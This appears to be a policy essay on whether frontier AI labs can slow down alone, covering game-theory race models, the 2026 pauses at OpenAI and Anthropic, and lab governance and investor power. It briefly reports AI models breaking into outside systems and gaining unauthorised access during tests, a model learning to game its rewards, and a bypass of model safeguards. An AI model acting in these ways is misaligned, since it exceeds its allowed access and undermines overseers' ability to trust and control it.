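*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) drops the assumption that the winner takes all. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize but does not guarantee it. A lab that is a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are tied. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three have at stake.

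When the three labs race, each puts half its computing power into making AI more capable. They finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability to 6%.

If one lab alone slowed to the pace of the common rule, its rivals would ease off only a little, putting 35% of their computing power into this research. The probability of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a drop just over a quarter as large as the common rule achieves. Under the model's formula for the prize, the slow lab's chance of winning would fall from one in three to about 1%. If the lab instead cut this research only to 10% of its computing power, it would still have about a 19% chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe would be 68%.

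These numbers support premise 1 for drastic slowdowns. For moderate ones, they suggest that a lab loses more the more it slows, which fits better with pressure narrowing a lab's choices than with pressure leaving it only one. The numbers are only illustrative, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at half their computing power. The model also leaves out income from customers, so we can't tell from it whether a slower lab could support itself with income from its existing products.

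Gan also doubts that a voluntary pledge to keep to the slow common pace would hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord leaves their incentive to race essentially unchanged.

### When a disaster is worse than losing

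In the 2013 model, a disaster is never worse for a team than the victory of a rival it hates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows the cost of losing control of AI to exceed anything a winner could gain. In its model, two states each choose between a full pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.

Both states pause if that cost is high enough, and both race if it is low, especially when they are nearly level. In between, some conditions produce a stag hunt, and others produce what Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses out of fear of catastrophe while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up. This case is the closest to premise 1, and it depends on the two sides judging the same danger differently because one is ahead. A pause is easier to sustain when winning brings a smaller advantage.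 Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited now but growing as people see uncontrolled AI as more dangerous.

Fear of disaster may not be enough to stop firms from racing. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual work. In this model, firms race above a critical market size even though reaching AGI has negative expected value.

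### When waiting has advantages

A cautious company is not always at a disadvantage. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. If going first brings a large advantage, competition leads firms to deploy too early. But a firm may also let its rivals experiment first, since it can learn from their experience without bearing the risk. A lab that can learn this way might gain by releasing its model second.

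Safety research could itself speed up the race. In Gan's model, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. The research still makes catastrophe less likely, but a safety researcher who ignored this effect would overestimate the benefit.

### When rivals can respond

Real labs make many decisions and can react to one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than a firm's top speed. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race or practise pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of AI progress, here to the speed of safety knowledge.

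In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed. There are then three possibilities:

- If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is not stable and the firms race. They also earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so they would not want an agreement.
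- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable, as in a stag hunt.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and permanent racing is not. A leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows.

For instance, if α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the boundaries are disaster rates of 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advances faster, with g at 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.25 and 0.5. Firms give up less growth by waiting for safety when safety knowledge advances quickly, so they will wait at lower levels of risk.

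In the middle range, both firms can keep to the slower pace because each knows that if it cheated, the other would speed up and the race would resume. This works less well if a firm can develop a model in secret and reveal it only at release, because it may have built up a lead by then. When the risk is moderate and its ceiling is low enough, the firms keep to the slower pace only if the time between development and release is short.

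That can be reconciled with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information adds to the danger. Their teams use information to see who is ahead in a race that happens once, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms use it to catch a cheat while there is still time to respond. A lab that published its exact position but hid its next training run might therefore add to the danger by showing rivals who is ahead, without letting them detect cheating in time to respond.

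*Racing to Ruin* contains a more hopeful result for a lab that stops first. In its model, if monitoring is fast, the rival soon notices and stops too, so the first lab loses only the small advantage the rival gains in the meantime. This depends on the rival preferring to stop once it knows it has won.

People may behave less calmly than the firms in these models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which being behind in the race was linked to unsafe choices by human players. This is modest evidence that a lab that believes it is losing will take risks, since the race was short and artificial and the finding came from exploratory analysis. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so the experiment doesn't show how people act when a disaster would hit everyone.

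### The argument from China

A rule that bound every American lab would stop them from overtaking one another, but one could still object that a country that slows alone might be overtaken. On 8 September 2026, at an event hosted by Breitbart, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also quoted him as saying that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. According to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), he added that there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won.

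Taken literally, Bessent's reason fits a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, America would do better to race even if China paused, so China's intentions wouldn't matter. In a stag hunt, America's best choice depends on what China intends to do. If officials in Beijing expect Washington to race, each country may race only because it expects the other to.

Analysts disagree about which game-theory model fits the two countries. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, rank the outcomes as in a stag hunt. They think a country does best if neither side races, next best if it races alone, worse if both race, and worst if only the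 other side races.

Katzke and Futerman reach the same view by examining why anyone would race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. The usual reason is that it would bring a decisive military advantage. They argue that if it would, the race is also extremely dangerous for the winner. A rival about to lose might attack first or steal the technology, and losing control of such a system would endanger the country that built it. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enormous power over their fellow citizens.

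Suppose a self-interested America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as losing control, it would still build the system, because building is the smaller risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to accept a double-digit risk by this reasoning, and compares several powers doing so to global Russian roulette. An agreement that brought the chance of China building one below 10% would reverse America's choice, which is why verification is so important.

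Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers how long a country could safely pause if a follower were six months behind. If the leader stopped completely, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and that source shrinks as the gap closes. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. So even without an agreement, a country with a real lead could safely delay for a limited time.

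A mutual pause could last longer. Each country would watch the other and restart if it caught the other cheating. In Gan's model, this works as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the pause. But both sides keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted could catch up. Catching up would take 12 months at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. In the main example, the agreement needs at least 6.89 months of warning, so it becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the start. Gan's figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they give reason to expect that a longer pause would need better verification.

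Rivals have agreed to detailed verification before. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the closest precedent is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on technical limits and elaborate compliance checks. The precedent is mixed, because Russia later suspended its part in a successor agreement and accused the United States of breaking it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers how governments could check that labs had stopped research on more capable models while they continued to run existing ones. A technical body staffed by some of the signatory countries might carry out the checks.

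Treasury Secretary Bessent's position softened somewhat after September. By early October, he was criticising AI "alarmism" but also calling greater cooperation with China desirable, International Business Times reported in *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). In November, he outlined a dialogue in which the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models and communicate about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development, so neither side yet has a limit to verify.

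## What happened when labs slowed and when they did not

Premise 1 is that rivals overtake a lab that slows alone. Until 2026, most of the evidence about it came from labs that hurried. Such cases can show that a rival affects how careful a lab is, but not what would have happened if the lab had taken longer. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both temporarily slowed parts of their work, and a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models for 19 days. These delays test the premise more directly, though on a small scale.

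### Shorter tests at OpenAI

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could speak as well as write, on 13 May 2024. Two months later, the *Washington Post* reported that the company had given its safety staff one week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and had planned the launch party before anyone knew the results. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference, which opened on 14 May.

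In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, and one recalled that it took two months to discover some of its dangerous capabilities. People familiar with the testing blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

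Both explanations could be true. OpenAI had few serious rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by 2025, so the shorter tests fit the idea that competition makes labs less careful. But an automated test can do in a day what used to take a person weeks, and the number of days alone doesn't measure how much scrutiny was lost.

These reports are weaker evidence that OpenAI had no choice. If it had launched GPT-4o a week later, it would have lost some publicity to Google, but it is hard to believe that it would have lost its place among the leading labs. It looks like the company could have survived the delay and its executives preferred not to wait. A safety researcher asking for another week would have had to overcome the executives' priorities, which can be as hard as overcoming a real threat to the company.

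### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Labs have also allowed for competition in their written safety rules. When OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the other developer's.

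Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a broader condition. The company's adoption of some protections may depend on whether others adopt them, because it reasoned that these protections do little good unless the whole field uses them. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a similar provision. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because this would add little to the risk. It promised that it would then press the US government to regulate.

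These clauses exist because a safeguard that stops one model from helping to build a weapon achieves little if a rival's model will help anyone who asks. This reason differs slightly from premise 1, since a lab could accept it without fearing that it would lose customers. But the clauses do make a rival's carelessness a formal factor in how careful the lab must be.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, published in September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models became more powerful than its safeguards could handle. Anthropic removed that commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a June 2026 essay about the company's plans to go public. Anthropic replaced it with regular risk reports and safety goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. It also turned some safeguards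 into recommendations for the whole industry.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the policy, if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic still makes a narrower promise. If it has a significant lead and the danger is serious, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses the lead. This comes close to writing premise 1 into company policy, since how long Anthropic promises to wait depends on how far behind its rivals are.

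The research organisation GovAI largely accepted Anthropic's reasoning for the change, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. GovAI noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and thought an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But it also warned that other companies had modelled their rules on Anthropic's and might now back away from them too. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* is harsher, and argues that Anthropic dropped the commitment because its competitors, and investors who expected fast growth, would never have let the company keep it.

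The revision is good evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe premise 1, at least for a long pause. It is weaker evidence that the premise is true, because keeping its promise had not let any rival overtake Anthropic. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model of racing teams, the leader gives up precautions to avoid being overtaken, and so is never overtaken.

The revision was also a poor predictor of what Anthropic did next. According to the essay, the odds on a prediction market that the company would ever pause had fallen from about one in three to about 2% by June 2026. But by the end of November, Anthropic had paused some of its training for several weeks and postponed the start of its next frontier model.

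### The delays of 2026

The main delays differed in what stopped and in who stopped it:

| Delay | Length | Who decided | What stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June to July | 19 days | US Commerce Department | All customer access to the two models |
| OpenAI, summer | Two weeks, longer for the largest planned run | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release |
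| Anthropic, August | Several weeks | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
| Anthropic, November to January | At least six weeks | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model |

"Overtaken" could mean that a rival has a better model, that customers have left, or that funders have lost interest. These need not happen together. A lab may have the second-best model for a month and lose few customers, because businesses take time to switch.

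### OpenAI's summer pauses

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the remaining work piece by piece.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet its stricter security rules. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would also slow the launch.

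On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning. Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs went ahead to check how the models behaved. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that work on customer products also continued. OpenAI had never paused any part of AI development over safety before.

OpenAI made the decision itself, but Forlini pointed out that its *Preparedness Framework* had already committed it to pause if a model reached the Critical threshold. Leaders can agree to such a rule before they know which launch it will delay. By August, dropping the rule would have meant breaking a public promise a few weeks after an embarrassing security failure.

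OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring an activity would add about 20% to the computing power that activity uses. This extra use will continue long after the pause. Experts who spoke to *Fortune* put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI gave no figure for lost sales or customers.

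Fortune (2026) reported on 8 September that OpenAI had begun rolling out Astra, now called GPT-6 Astra, to the public a few days earlier. The rollout began about four weeks after the company first warned of a possible Critical rating. OpenAI remained one of the leading labs.

OpenAI's pause is not a clean example of a lab slowing alone, because Anthropic, its closest rival, was slowing down in the same month after its own models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, reported that the company had paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some of the riskiest parts were still waiting for review. Anthropic was therefore not free to use the whole of August to get ahead.

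Neither company had promised the other anything, as far as their announcements show. Both had reason to pause after similar accidents. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described them as competing to look more attentive to safety while trying not to slow so much that customers left for a more capable model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, welcomed the pauses as a first step, but he wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, and thought the companies still lacked serious preventative controls.

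Anthropic had made quieter changes earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system behind them, and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. That spring, it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work.

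This reorganisation did not visibly hurt the business. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). But customers that spring were mostly paying for models Anthropic had already built, and a research delay may not affect sales until the next model is late.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

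A lab that chooses when to pause will tend to do so when a delay would do it little harm. If such pauses turn out to do little harm, that may only show that executives avoided the more damaging ones. A better test would be a stop imposed from outside, at a time the lab did not choose. The government's order of June 2026 is the closest example.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, a US government directive barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff, from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. The company could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that officials seemed worried about a way to bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the flaws found this way were minor and that other companies'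 models could find them too.

On 26 June the government let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5 again, as Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* reported. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*, and Anthropic restored customer access the next day.

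Anthropic's revenue then rose to $17 billion in the third quarter. Quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, and also fell in dollars, from nearly $7 billion to $5.4 billion. Nearly all of the suspension fell in the second quarter, when growth was much faster. It may still have slowed growth later, as a critic of slowing down could argue, if customers who tried a rival in June stayed there. Nolan reported that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters. Adding that back would raise third-quarter growth only to about 52%, so most of the slowdown must have had other causes. One may be that it is harder for a company to more than double its sales in three months once they are already very large.

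Investors and forecasters were worried at the time. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimated what Anthropic would be worth in 90 days. Its pessimistic estimate was about $627 billion during the ban and recovered towards $720 billion after the government lifted it, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. FutureSearch thus treated the suspension mainly as a sign that something much worse might follow, such as a long ban. Anthropic later listed its shares on 19 November.

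Several things make the suspension hard to interpret:

- *The models were new.* Customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. The investment newsletter Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed* made this point, and added that two revenue readings about ten weeks apart cannot isolate the effect of a 19-day suspension.
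- *Older models kept working.* The order left Anthropic's other models alone, including those behind its coding tool, Claude Code.
- *Rivals were affected too.* OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models around the time Fable 5 returned, as *Fable’s Return and Fallout* noted, which may have drawn some customers away. On the other hand, Fortune (2026) suggested in June that OpenAI might hesitate over its next release for fear of a similar order.
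- *Customers knew who was responsible.* A business might wait for a supplier that the government has shut down, but leave one that keeps it waiting by choice.

Most of these would make the suspension look less damaging than a delay that Anthropic chose. However, a sudden withdrawal disrupts existing users rather than only disappointing people who were expecting a launch. The ban also kept Anthropic's foreign staff from using the company's own best models, which an ordinary release delay would not do.

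*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the episode should not be treated as a pause. The government withdrew a finished product, following an official's reading of export law, and made no decision about whether Anthropic should train its next model. The case is therefore limited evidence about training, but as evidence about releases, it still counts against the idea that a leading lab can't survive three weeks without its best product.

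### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic's next delay was longer and did concern training. In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the company's chief executive announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Anthropic wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough.

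Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. It had already moved dozens in the preceding months, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These moves could slow the company for longer than the delay itself, since those people will not be improving the next model when its training begins.

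Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to twelve months. If Anthropic was two months ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival kept going at full speed, the delay would use up most of that lead. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wrote in a footnote to the essay that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time.

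A week of delay also means giving up more progress than it used to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks of late 2026 as it did in twelve weeks of late 2025. If rivals have sped up similarly, a lab with the same lead in ability may be able to delay for fewer weeks before they catch up.

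Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors do not punish every delay, but one day's share price is weak evidence. Nolan noted that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated over the weekend, and buyers may have been reacting to those. The delay also did not affect Anthropic's existing products. The company had released new versions of Fable and Mythos three weeks earlier, so it had new models to sell during the delay.

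It is too early to know whether a rival will overtake Anthropic because of the delay. Pretraining has not begun, and the resulting model will reach customers some time after that.

Some observers doubt that the delay sets Anthropic back as much as it seems to. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its chips for later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that presenting an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause would be so brazen that someone inside would probably expose it. A third pointed to the staff transfers, which are harder to explain as part of a normal cycle.

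In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was also cautious about Amodei's claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agreed that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the near term, but wrote that at other times it doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways outsiders can't easily see.

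### The 14-day waiting rule

Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a rule that gives an unusually direct measure of race pressure. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the rule as an experiment meant to be a small step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions of themselves.

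Amodei thinks the law should require companies to wait much longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more powerful model in this way. Anthropic's voluntary wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long. Ordinary caution about a new procedure may explain some of the gap, but we would also expect a gap like this from a lab that can accept some delay alone and much more if its rivals have to wait too.

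The rule suggests what a safety researcher at such a lab might achieve. A researcher who argued for 21 days instead of 14 would be asking for one more week, which is less than other delays the company has absorbed. But arguing for 90 days would mean asking Anthropic to do alone what its chief executive wants the law to require of everyone.

### Premise 1 by length of delay

A sceptic could reply that short delays by rich companies are weak evidence about the effects of long ones. OpenAI and Anthropic were both leading the field when they slowed, and Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Much of the lab's work also continued during most of the delays. A smaller company that was already behind might not recover from a month's delay, and even a leader might not recover from a year's.

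No frontier lab has tried a long pause alone, as sceptics point out, but this doesn't show that a lab couldn't survive one, because the people in charge have other reasons not to try. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he also expects great benefits from AI and believes that companies can build it safely. An executive with those views might refuse a two-year pause even if the company could easily survive it.

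A commenter on StanislavKrym's post made a similar argument with numbers. If AI has about an 80% chance of turning out well when the more careful lab builds it quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does, then the careful lab makes things worse by stopping alone. This argument is about what would be best for the world, so it applies whether or not stopping would put the lab out of business. Critics of the labs would dispute both percentages, and someone who thought the two chances were close would see much less reason for the lab to keep going.

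Premise 1 therefore needs to specify the length of the delay. The record so far is against it for a leading lab that slows by two to four weeks. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and Anthropic lost its best models for nearly three, and both remained among the leaders. The cases are few, and OpenAI's main rival was slowing down at the same time, but nothing in them suggests that a delay of this length ruins a well-funded lab.

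It is an open question whether the premise holds for a delay of between six weeks and a few months. The leading American labs are roughly that far apart, so the answer will depend on how far ahead a lab is when it slows and how much of its research continues. Anthropic's current delay is at the short end of this range and will be the first real test.

If a lab stops for longer than its lead while its rivals carry on, premise 1 is true almost by definition, because the lab will be behind when it starts again. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a year's pause would almost certainly put a lab behind. It is uncertain how much this would harm the lab. It could still sell its existing models and learn from its rivals' published work, and it might catch up later if it could keep paying for chips and staff.

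## How investors press on a lab's decisions

Premise 2 is that labs depend on capital from suppliers who will not wait for a slower lab. These suppliers can press on a lab in three ways: through votes and board seats, through the terms of their contracts, and through the lab's need for the next round of money or computing power. A lab can be well protected against one of these and exposed to another.

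### What a public benefit corporation must balance

Shareholders of an ordinary company elect its directors, who choose the chief executive. If enough shareholders dislike a delay, they can elect directors who will end it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made this difficult, and both are also public benefit corporations.

Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company, to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before listing its shares, gives the company's public purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

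The law doesn't specify how much weight a board must give each of these interests. A board could defend holding back a dangerous model for a year, and could probably also defend releasing it on time. Delaware judges generally accept the balance directors choose if the directors are well informed and have no personal stake in the decision. Only shareholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce the duty to balance these interests, so a member of the public who fears harm from a model cannot.

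The legal form therefore allows directors to be cautious but does not require it. It may also give them less additional freedom than it seems to, because directors of ordinary companies can usually argue that avoiding a disaster is good for business. Still, the law does not force directors of Anthropic or OpenAI to put profit first.

### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus set out five classes of common stock:

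| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** (one share) | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| **F** (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the other directors | No |
| **E** | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| **A** | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
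| **N** | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

Anthropic's trust, which is meant to consist of five people with no financial interest in the company, chooses four of the seven directors. The founders' single share determines who fills the other three seats. Even if all the other shareholders voted together to replace the chief executive's allies, they would lose. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

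The founders would keep their 50.1% of the votes even if they gave away nearly all their ordinary shares, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. They could lose control in two ways. If most of them cannot agree on how to vote the share that carries this majority, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so shareholders could not replace all the directors at once.

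Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with money and computing power, hold non-voting Class N shares. Before the listing, investors had slightly more say. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) described a board on which preferred shareholders elected one of the seven directors. An unpublished investors' agreement probably gave that director some additional powers.

It is less clear how well the structure protects a cautious decision from Anthropic's own leaders. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported that the trust can block important decisions, but that the company has not disclosed the terms. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks more like a good governance body than an AI safety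 one. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said he had seen no explicit requirement for managers to defer to the board on releasing a dangerous model.

The lack of votes did not deter investors from buying Anthropic's shares, though they might have paid more under an ordinary structure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some would discount the stock because of the public benefit status alone. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) still described the same voting structure and gave a price range of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

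Investors may have expected Anthropic's founders to want growth anyway. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as playing down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and as ruling out a unilateral slowdown. A month later, 11 days after the listing, Anthropic announced a six-week delay in training its next model. New shareholders who had expected full speed had no vote to use against the delay.

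### Who votes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its commercial company as a public benefit corporation controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, a step often called its recapitalisation. Although the foundation took only a 26% stake, slightly less than Microsoft's at the time, it controls the company through its power to appoint and remove every director.

A memorandum with California's attorney general also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee authority to halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. The chief executive or a delegate normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee would have to overrule management to stop a release.

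Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thought the arrangement was stronger than OpenAI's earlier proposals but told Stokel-Walker that for directors on both boards "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has partly addressed this. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the commercial board without a vote.

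Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's listed parent company, and has no separate shareholders. Alphabet is an ordinary corporation, and its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for more independence, including a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Google ended the talks in 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that year. A researcher at Google DeepMind is therefore well shielded from outside investors, but the lab's leaders answer to a parent company that sells products.

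Outside shareholders at all three labs would struggle to force a faster release by voting for it. If investors do pressure the labs to release faster, that pressure must come mainly through contracts or the labs' need for money.

### Contract terms

The best-known condition investors have placed on a frontier lab concerned OpenAI's structure. Investors who put $6.6 billion into the company in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, but said it could reduce the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

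Half of a $40 billion round depended on OpenAI restructuring by a deadline. This was a strong incentive, and OpenAI finished with two months to spare. It had first proposed a structure in which the nonprofit would give up control, but it abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank went ahead anyway. The investors had enough power to make OpenAI restructure by a certain date, but they did not get the most commercial version of the change because public officials were able to keep the nonprofit in charge.

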